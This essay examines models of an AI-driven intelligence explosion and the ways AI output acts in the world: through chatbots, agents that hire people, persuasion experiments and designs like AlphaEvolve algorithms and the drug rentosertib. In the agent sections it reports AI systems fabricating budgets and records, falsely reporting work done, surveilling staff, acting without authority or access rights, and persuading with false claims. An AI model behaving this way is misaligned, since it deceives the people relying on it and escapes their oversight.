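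This kind of feedback has long existed in chip design, where better chips make it possible to run better design tools, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* But people still did most of the research on chips, and the world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. If AI did all the research, the research workforce could grow as fast as AI improved. Chan and his 21 co-authors, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, concentrate on software. A company can use better software almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

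### The simplest model

Let A stand for the ability of AI systems. The simplest model makes the speed of improvement depend on the ability reached so far:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, k sets the overall pace, and r describes how strongly ability affects further progress. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the rate of improvement, so A grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If r is between 0 and 1, A keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps increasing, and A passes every finite level before a specific date, where the curve has a vertical asymptote.

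Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year. With r = 1.5, the solution is A = 1/(1 − t/2)², which blows up at two years:

| Time | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 1 year | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 years | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 years | 4 | 7.4 | no finite value |

After six months the three curves are almost the same, so early measurements would have to be very precise to tell them apart.

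Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become infinite. If a model's curve reaches an asymptote at some date, something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit, must slow growth before that date. The curve may still be a good guide until growth slows.

### Where r comes from

Two effects decide whether r is above 1. Both appear in a model of economic growth that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord writes it as

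dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is the productivity of each researcher.

The parameter λ accounts for researchers duplicating work and getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.62 times as fast, since 2^0.7 ≈ 1.62. The parameter β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, doubling A cuts the percentage growth rate to 71 per cent of what it was.

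With a fixed human staff, growth in this model therefore slows. AI changes that by making L depend on A. Suppose AI does all the research, and A measures how efficiently its software uses computing power. With a fixed amount of computing power C, doubling the efficiency doubles the number of copies a company can run, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

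This is the simple model again, with k = δC^λ and r = 1 + λ − β. When λ is greater than β, r is above 1, and the extra researchers speed up progress more than the shortage of easy ideas slows it down. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2, and each doubling of A raises the percentage growth rate by 15 per cent.

I. J. Good wrote that once a machine could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this may not follow, because even if machines do all the research, progress can slow when the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

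Ord also points out that this version of the model describes an explosion of labour, because A measures how many copies a company can run, not how intelligent each copy is. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since AI could work on becoming more intelligent as well as more efficient.

### Growth without an asymptote

In the simple model, any growth that outpaces every exponential also becomes infinite at a finite date. Ord shows that this result depends on the formula chosen. If dA/dt = A log A and A starts at 10, it passes 500 after one year, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. This is far faster than exponential growth, but A remains finite at every date.

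To see whether a curve has an asymptote, add up the time that each small gain takes. If the rate of improvement at ability A is f(A), a small gain dA takes dA/f(A). The asymptote exists only if the total time for the climb to infinity,

∫ dA / f(A)

is finite. For A^1.5 it is, and for A log A it isn't. Ord suggests that the A log A curve could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each becomes slightly more productive as their number grows, because they learn from one another.

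This is more than a minor exception because AI improves in steps, not continuously as the equations assume. Each step takes one generation time, the time from an AI system to the improved successor it helped to build. If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a limited number of generations can fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount of ability, so the total stays finite, even if every gain is much larger than the one before. An asymptote requires the generation time to shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period.

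Suppose each generation doubles A, starting from 1. The first takes 6 months, the second 3 and the third 1.5. If the times kept halving, they would add up to 12 months, and A would reach an asymptote after one year. Now suppose that no generation can take less than 1.5 months:

| Time | A if generations keep halving | A if they stay at 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 2 |
| 9 months | 4 | 4 |
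| 10.5 months | 8 | 8 |
| 12 months | no finite value | 16 |
| 24 months | – | 4,096 |

Eight generations of 1.5 months fit into a year, so from then on A grows exponentially, by a factor of 256 a year. If every generation had taken 6 months, A would have reached only 16 after two years. The minimum generation time removes the asymptote but still leaves very rapid growth. Premise 3 requires only that fast growth last long enough for AI to get from expert level to far beyond it.

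The minimum length of a generation depends on what the AI is improving. Ord estimates that developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology would take decades, designing a better first stage of training takes months, and rewriting the program around a model takes seconds. But that program is a small part of the system, so improvements to it alone would soon run out. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Companies can shorten the cycle by training an existing model further instead of starting again, though nobody knows the limits of this approach.

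Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. Progress would begin at the exponential pace set by human researchers and accelerate as AI shortened the time between generations of AI systems. Once that time could get no shorter, growth would be exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, ability would level off as it approached a ceiling.

That ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence. It might be set by what silicon chips or neural networks can do, or by a lack of training data for some skills. Progress could also stall earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started the process. An intelligence explosion could therefore happen and still end before producing a system that far surpasses experts in most fields.

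### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists usually report the ratio λ/β, which is above 1 exactly when r is. The evidence puts it close to 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, relies on Erdil and colleagues' 2024 study of software research, which estimated the ratio at 0.83 for computer chess. The standard error was 0.15, so a true value of 1 would be only slightly more than one standard error away. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economic effects of AI automation, uses the same study's figure of about 1.25 as typical of several software fields. The DeepMind paper calls the evidence inconclusive.

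Chan and colleagues use later estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for three subfields of AI research. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with 90 per cent ranges of 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two ranges include values at which progress would slow down.

Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which makes r 1.39. With these values, each doubling of A raises the percentage growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes only 76 per cent as long. Software improvements currently double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If AI took over all the research and progress began at that pace, nine doublings would take

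4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

Progress would then be more than ten times as fast, so what now takes a year would take about five weeks. Chan and colleagues stress that this assumes the returns stay the same and nothing else slows progress.

The λ of 1.40 is suspicious because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast. Ord's version of Jones's model limits λ to at most 1 because researchers get in each other's way. Setting λ to 1 and keeping the ratio λ/β the same lengthens the 17 months to about 23.

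The time needed to train each new generation of systems is a bigger problem. The doubling times in this calculation add up to less than 19 months, so the tenfold speed-up comes less than two months before the model's asymptote. The ninth doubling takes about two weeks. If new systems still need three-month training runs, their improvements can't feed back into the research that quickly, and progress would probably fall behind the calculated curve well before then.

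Progress could also be faster than estimated. The estimate starts from today's pace, but full automation would add research labour equivalent to millions of top researchers, according to Chan and colleagues. Most estimates of the returns also leave out gains from later training and better tools. These omissions could be large, but nobody has measured how they compare with the delays.

### Whether computing power blocks the loop

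AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as labour, but the derivation of r includes only labour. A company whose chips can run 100 large experiments a month can't run more by adding researchers. The objection is that a fast-growing AI workforce would soon have more ideas than it could test.

Better researchers might choose their experiments more carefully and learn more from each, so Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well research labour can replace computing power, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing power. If it is below 1, labour helps only up to a point, and the shortage eventually stops the acceleration. Software progress could then become explosive only if it made new ideas so much easier to find that even a fixed human staff could cause the explosion. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly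 implausible.

They estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and labour substitute for each other, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies used more of it per employee. A stronger response to the price change implies a higher σ. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that computing power wouldn't block an explosion.

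Their other model counts experiments close in size to the largest AI models, and these experiments became more expensive as the AI models grew. It gave a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would produce no extra progress.

The data are too limited to show which model is right, with only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments as for final training runs. An incorrect ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both results could be wrong.

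More efficient software doesn't remove the bottleneck in the second model. If a new method halves the computing power an experiment needs, the company can also train a larger model with the same chips, and experiments at that larger scale need as much computing power as before. A stronger objection to the model is that researchers can often learn from small experiments. If tests at a thousandth of full size reliably predicted full-size results, a company could run a thousand times as many. The number would still be limited, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

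That may be difficult, because some improvements show their value only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind most language models, which brings relatively small gains when training uses little computing power. The past gains behind the estimates of λ and β may therefore have depended on growing computing power. If so, the returns would be lower with a fixed number of chips.

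However, the world's AI computing capacity is also growing, by about 3.3-fold a year according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Better AI brings in money for more chips, which could keep progress accelerating even if software improvements alone couldn't. But data centres take time to build, so this feedback loop is slower than one that runs through software.

### How much of the research AI does now

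AI's share of research work has risen quickly. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote more than 80 per cent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. The proportion of research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August.

These are the company's own figures, and they measure the share of the work AI does rather than the gain in speed. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.

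Cunningham and colleagues report that Anthropic compared the research decisions of its staff with those of its models. Claude models released in 2025 made better decisions than the staff half the time, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time. An automated system has also generated research ideas, run the experiments and written a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, although workshops can have lower standards than the main conference. However, GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

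Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether all this is enough for AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- **Return to research:** the percentage gain in software efficiency from 1 per cent more research effort. This is about 1, because both have roughly tripled each year.
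- **Effect of AI on research:** the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index.
- **Effect of efficiency on ability:** the rise in the index for a given proportional gain in efficiency. This is about 6.5, judging by how scores have risen with training compute.

Each additional point must therefore raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. To meet that threshold, the rise would have to make research more than nine times as productive. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain, or 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think even this is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would be about 4 per cent per point.

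By this estimate, AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the rate would be 19 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, and Chan and colleagues expect newer systems to be approaching the threshold. Crossing it wouldn't guarantee an explosion, since the returns could fall again later.

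Progress might also accelerate only in skills that are useful for AI research. AI is likely to help most on tasks whose results it can easily check, such as making code run faster. Some of these gains are limited, because a program that already achieves 50 per cent of the maximum possible efficiency can only double its efficiency once. Better software might also improve models much faster in mathematics and programming than in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues consider such narrow acceleration more likely in the near term than broad acceleration, although a system built for narrow tasks could discover a learning method that helps with everything else.

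ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that Wang, who leads Meta's superintelligence laboratory, called AI research "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis" and concluded that AI could soon automate such research. His comparison leaves out how much easier a proof is to check than a research plan. AI research also routinely includes designing tests of AI, and models were still poor at this in METR's trial.

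### Forecasts of the passage to superintelligence

The best-known early survey is by Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. In 2012 and 2013 they asked four groups to suppose that a machine could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions after that. The median estimates were 10 per cent within two years and 75 per cent within 30 years.

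| Group | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence | 15% | 90% |
| Greek AI researchers | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 5% | 50% |

People most interested in general AI are overrepresented in the combined figures. They gave 72 of the 170 responses, and their response rate was 65 per cent, compared with 29 per cent for the most-cited authors. The survey also leaves out the period between two and 30 years, where much of the present disagreement lies. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which cites a 2024 survey led by Grace, researchers' answers about the probability of an intelligence explosion have stayed fairly stable over time.

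Newer forecasts mostly concern the steps that would lead to an intelligence explosion. In a small METR study from August 2025, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective computing power would triple by 2029, while superforecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026 Jack Clark of Anthropic, a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

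Chan and colleagues give no probability for an explosion, but they cite tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028. METR's time horizons illustrate how to arrive at such a date. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 1,500 hours by June 2028, or nine months of full-time work, though AI would still fail at half the tasks of that length.

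If AI could do all AI research by the end of 2028, the tenfold speed-up would come in mid-2030 by Chan and colleagues' calculation, or near the end of 2030 with λ set to 1. Both dates hold only if λ is greater than β and computing power and training time don't limit the research. If β were greater than λ, software progress would slow down even after AI had taken over all the research.

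## Acting through people and online services

However capable a system becomes, its output is only text, sound, images or commands until someone or something acts on it. Premise 4 says that this output can have large effects in the world. A route to action is a chain of steps by which a program's output becomes such an effect. It has three links:

1. An output channel, such as a chat window, an email account or a connection to a supplier's ordering system.
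2. Someone or something that carries the output out, such as a reader, an employee or another program.
3. Feedback that tells the program what happened.

For example, someone asks a chatbot how to fix a dripping tap. They read the answer on the screen, change the washer, and tell the chatbot that the tap still drips.

Feedback matters most in long plans. If a plan has five steps and each works 80 per cent of the time, the whole plan works only 33 per cent of the time (0.8⁵). If the program notices each failure and can retry that step once, with the same chance of success, each step works 96 per cent of the time and the whole plan works 82 per cent of the time.

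The second link can be an online service. When an agent orders stock from a supplier's website, software takes the payment and warehouse staff pack the boxes as they would for any other customer. The agent doesn't have to persuade anyone, and the staff may never learn that a program placed the order. Account owners normally give the agent access to their accounts, although in 2026 AI agents also accessed external computer systems without authorisation.

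### The objection that a program cannot touch anything

A program can affect the world without hands, just as an accountant can work for a client from home. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares address the common objection to premise 4 that a program has no hands in *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that an AI could get people to act for it by paying, tricking, blackmailing or just asking them, and they point out that some crime bosses have run their empires from prison.

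One of their examples is a language model that "caused hundreds to show up to a non-existent Halloween parade". News reports don't support that version. On 31 October 2024 a crowd gathered in central Dublin for a parade nobody had organised. BBC News' *Hundreds gather at hoax Dublin Halloween parade* put the crowd in the hundreds and reported that it disrupted trams for about half an hour, while CBS News' *Dublin Halloween parade hoax dupes thousands* put it in the thousands. The false listing came from a website that made money from advertising. Its owner blamed a human writer who had reused details of an earlier event, according to The Irish Post (2024), and said that AI had done 10 or 20 per cent of the work. He had his reputation to protect, so his account may not be accurate. But the reports establish only that a false web page can draw a large crowd, whether a person or an AI wrote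 it.

### What leaders have that programs lack

Human leaders also act mostly through others. When a prime minister wants a hospital built, she approves a budget, officials sign contracts, and builders do the work because they expect to be paid. If she loses an election, she is as intelligent as before, but nobody will follow her instructions, because much of her power came from the trust, law and money that went with her office. Even a crime boss in prison relies on the loyalty, fear and subordinates he had before his arrest.

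JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by a lawyer, explains that an AI agent is not a legal person, so when it hires someone, the contract has to belong to its developer, the account owner or the platform that arranged the job. The law hasn't settled which of them an unpaid worker could sue. Wages also have to be paid by card or bank transfer, which normally requires an account in a person's or company's name.

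But a company can provide a program with all these things. The commentary cites a 1986 thought experiment by the legal theorist Meir Dan-Cohen, in which a company gradually replaces its workers with machines, hands its decisions to computers and buys back its own shares, until it has no human staff or owners. Dan-Cohen argued that nothing in corporate law would prevent this and that outsiders would hardly notice. Real experiments so far have been much more modest, with people in charge of the company behind the agent. The comparison with leaders is therefore fair for a program with an institution behind it, and such a program could lose its influence as abruptly as the prime minister did.

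### People who ask for advice

People who ask a chatbot for advice are already willing to listen, so it can influence them without having authority over them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes about politics.

Small effects add up at this scale. If 300 million people each ask a model one practical question a week, and the answer changes what one in a thousand of them does, that is 300,000 changed decisions a week. It would take 10 million equally influential human advisers, each seeing 30 people a week, to change as many. Copies of one model also share their mistakes, so a slight bias towards a certain medicine or investment would be the same in every conversation.

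However, the user chooses the subject and can ignore the answer, and the chatbot usually doesn't find out what happened next. It could therefore influence what millions of people buy or believe without being able to steer any of them through a plan.

Some users become attached to a particular model. Yudkowsky and Soares describe how many users protested when OpenAI switched off GPT-4o, partly to replace it with a model that flattered people less. They argue that a system deliberately trying to win supporters could do much better. That's plausible, but wanting a product back is very different from being willing to follow its instructions.

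### People who work for AI agents

Several groups have let AI agents organise or employ people, and the results show which steps in the process are weak. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes an early case in which four agents, with their own computers and a shared chat, chose to write an interactive story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. The agents worked about two hours a day.

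Over 26 days, the agents sent eight emails to venues. One venue cost $7,500, but the agents had no money because OpenAI's o3 had made up their budget. o3 later made up a mailing list of 93 people, and the agents spent four days searching for it, even after several humans told them it had never existed. By day 20, the project's staff had told them to give up on venues and pick a park.

The agents needed someone to run their event in person on 18 June 2025, so one of them, Claude Sonnet 3.7, asked on Twitter. Larissa Schiavo volunteered the day before the event, and within 15 minutes Claude had emailed her the place, the time and her duties. 23 people came. Schiavo writes that she agreed mainly because it sounded interesting and she was curious about what would happen. Fewer people would be curious if such requests were common.

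Running a business requires an agent to deal with people for months. In 2025 Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs put a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco lunchroom. It lost money at first, partly because staff persuaded it to sell metal cubes far below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that a second phase, with newer models and better tools, largely eliminated the loss-making weeks, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped much less. It approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this to the two agents having the same underlying model and therefore many of the same blind spots.

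The AI shopkeeper still made mistakes that a cautious human manager would probably avoid. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids. After a report of shoplifting, it tried to recruit an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, although this was below California's minimum wage and it had no authority to hire anyone. It also relied on people to stock the shelves and had to make every purchase through a human.

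Andon Labs then gave an agent much more freedom. In April 2026 the company opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an agent called Luna. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna had $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Blooloop reports that Luna chose the products, prices, opening hours and decor. It also advertised for staff, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers.

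The results were mixed. Luna made errors in the staff schedule and ordered too many candles, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). The OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, adds that Luna made false statements about what it had done, watched employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan. The founders' early figures were about $15,000 spent on stock and about $2,000 in sales, according to Particle.news' *AI Agent Runs San Francisco Store as Autonomous Boss*. New shops often spend more than they take in, so these figures don't show whether Luna did worse than a human manager would have. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely.

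Andon Labs formally employs Luna's staff and guarantees their pay, according to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The company also has an agent running a café in Sweden. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson says the café passed an inspection by the labour authorities. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Andon Labs News & Updates* lists 44,000 kronor (a few thousand dollars) in sales for the café but does not include its running costs.

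Petersson says he doesn't think humans could do much better than AI at running a vending machine, and he guesses that AI could run a business like Walmart in two years. His company has a commercial interest in this idea, and a test he carried out for the magazine Fortune had less favorable results. About 25 journalists asked an Andon Labs agent to buy supplies for a conference. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they weren't, and then ordered everything the night before. The supplies arrived just in time.

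In these experiments, agents had little trouble finding people to carry out their instructions, but much more trouble with feedback. With both the missing mailing list and the orders that existed only in the agent's notes, an agent kept acting on a wrong record of the world. Because these are failures of memory and judgement, better models may fix them, but having a body wouldn't help.

RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, gives a rough measure of how many people are willing to work for a program. AI agents can use it to post jobs, choose workers and pay them. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected all 303 public postings on 20 February, when the site claimed 539,000 registered workers. The median posting attracted 29 applications and offered $25 per worker.

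Much less work seems to have been done. Posters had marked only 37 jobs, or 12 per cent, as completed, and 35 of those showed none of their places for workers as filled. Only 99 postings came through channels designed for software, and a person could have been behind any of them. By July the site claimed more than 776,000 sign-ups, according to JURIST, but the tasks were still small, such as checking that a shop's address existed or watering a tree. People were willing to sign up, but the site is poor evidence that agents could organise them to do anything large.

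### An experiment on persuasion

An AI without money or authority could still try to change people's minds. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable analysis afterwards.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader and rated the proposal again. Chats typically lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The researchers measured each persuader's effect as how much more participants' ratings shifted than the control group's.

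| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them came back for eight hours of practice with a tool that let them argue with the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still lost by 4.1 points. None of the 318 estimates for individual humans was higher than the AI's average.

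The fourth experiment measured action by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7p per person and the AI by about 21p, roughly three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the 95 per cent interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5p to 11.6p, but the AI's lead of about 15p is clear.

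The AI seems to have won because it wrote more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under that limit, the AI made 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims was closely correlated with how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

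### Whether persuasion has a low ceiling

Some sceptics think that even a superintelligence could persuade people little better than a good salesperson can. No message would convince most parents to give away a child, however clever its author. People can also stop reading, and political advertising has long had small effects.

The experiment gives this view some support. At human speed the AI was no better than a coached debater, so there is no sign that it had found a new and more powerful kind of argument. Its average effect was about 13 points on a 100-point scale, which is well above the debaters' 8.3 but far short of controlling what people believe. But nobody has to limit an AI to human speed. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders. The systems tested were also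 far from superintelligent, so their results can't show how persuasive AI could become.

A low ceiling would also matter less than it seems, because getting help rarely requires changing a stubborn person's mind. Luna's employees wanted jobs, and the park event needed only one volunteer out of everyone who saw the request. If one person in 10,000 would agree to do something, asking a million people produces about 100 helpers. This works only for requests that somebody would accept, and when a program contacts a million people, many who object will also notice it.

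There is better evidence for doubting that the effects last. In September 2026, the researchers contacted the participants again, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

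This decay matters more for some actions than for others. A donation takes a minute, and the charity keeps the money even if the donor later loses interest. If a project needs people's help for years, whoever runs it would have to keep persuading them or start paying them.

The participants were also paid to have a long text conversation with a stranger, which is difficult to arrange outside a study. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a friend or a doctor might do better than the AI, and that people might respond differently face to face. They also leave open whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or grow. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, since many people talk to the same one week after week.

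## Ideas and designs that people carry out

People can work on a useful design for years without further persuasion. If a model proposes a drug that might treat a fatal disease, a company may pay chemists to make it and doctors to test it because it hopes to sell the drug. The model doesn't need goals, money or internet access for this to happen, and the work would continue even if its developer switched it off after a single answer.

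An agent that runs a shop needs memory and judgement over months. A design tool can lack both, because the people who use its output supply them. Those people can also stop at any step. How much this protects them depends on how well they can judge what they are building, which varies greatly between kinds of design:

| Design | What a computer can check first | What people still have to find out |
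|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether every step is valid | Nothing about its validity |
| Algorithm | Its speed and its results on test cases | How it copes with real data |
| Chip circuit | Whether it calculates the right answers | Whether the manufactured chip works |
| Material | Roughly how stable it should be | Whether anyone can make it, and its uses |
| Drug | How well it should fit its target | What it does in a human body |

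### Algorithms at Google

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind agent behind the 1 per cent cut in training time, works on designs that a computer can score. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the user normally supplies an evaluator, a program that grades each attempt. A language model takes some of the best programs so far and alters them. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), the system then compiles the new versions, scores them and keeps only the best of those that work correctly. This cycle can repeat until the computing budget runs out, and people need to look only at the best programs.

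Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that an algorithm designed by its AI system helps assign jobs to machines in Google's data centres and recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Another made one calculation used in training the Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. The calculation must originally have taken up only about 5 per cent of it.

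A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) listed further uses. In Spanner, a Google database, the agent cut the data written to storage for each request by 20 per cent. It found better rules for managing fast temporary memory in two days, where earlier work had taken people months. FM Logistic, a delivery company, used it to improve its routes by 10.4 per cent, saving over 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. In July 2026 Google made the agent available to all its cloud customers (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*).

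Google chose these examples and supplied the figures, so readers can't tell from them how often the agent finds nothing. Its record on more than 50 open problems in mathematics is more informative. It matched the best known solution about 75 per cent of the time, beat it 20 per cent of the time, and fell short about 5 per cent of the time.

Building the evaluator can take people a lot of work. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of the mathematical problems in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which scoring rules led to valid solutions and which constraints they had not thought to state. For example, an evaluator that scores delivery routes only by distance would give a good score to a short route down a street too narrow for lorries. The driver would find the mistake on the first day, but in other fields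 a scoring mistake could go unnoticed for years.

### A drug from target to trial

Rentosertib, a drug developed by the company Insilico Medicine, is the most advanced example of a design that people have to try. It is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Untreated patients typically survive two to three years. Existing drugs slow the disease but don't reverse it. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, describe how the company got from a list of genes to a drug that people could take:

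1. **Choosing a target.** Software ranked genes by how promising they looked for treatment, using tissue data from patients along with research papers, clinical trials and grant applications. Staff limited the search to one class of proteins and favoured new targets that a small molecule could reach. Of the five leading candidates, a protein called TNIK came first.
2. **Generating molecules.** Staff picked a pocket on the surface of TNIK and specified where a molecule should attach. A second AI program generated structures to fit.
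3. **Filtering and synthesis.** The company selected molecules that were new, looked suitable as drugs and would be practical to make. Chemists then made them and measured how well they blocked TNIK.
4. **Repairing the design.** The first good candidates bound tightly to TNIK but had other faults. Liver tissue broke them down quickly, they dissolved poorly, and they interfered with enzymes that process other drugs. Further rounds of design produced rentosertib.
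5. **Testing in cells and animals.** The drug reduced scarring in several experiments with mice and rats.
6. **Testing safety in people.** A trial with 78 healthy volunteers found no safety problem serious enough to stop development.

The fourth step shows why people have to make and test a drug. The software had correctly predicted that the molecules would fit TNIK, but the liver can still break down a molecule that fits well.

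Going from choosing a target to having a drug ready for formal safety studies took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* says three to five years is typical. Another review, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development*, warns that the company itself reported the timeline and an estimated cost of about $150,000. It is also unclear how many molecules the chemists had to make. DonanımHaber's *Tamamen yapay zeka ile tasarlanan bir ilaç* says the company tested only 78, but the safety trial also had 78 volunteers, so the outlet may have confused the two numbers.

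Choosing TNIK as the target was less of a leap than some descriptions suggest. Zuojun Xu, who leads the latest trial, said that nobody had previously linked TNIK to fibrosis, but the company's own paper cites earlier research connecting it to several processes that drive fibrosis. Other researchers had also already developed molecules to block it. The paper claims only that nobody had studied TNIK as a target for treating this disease. Software that finds a neglected possibility in existing research is still useful, and it needs no understanding of lungs beyond what researchers have already published.

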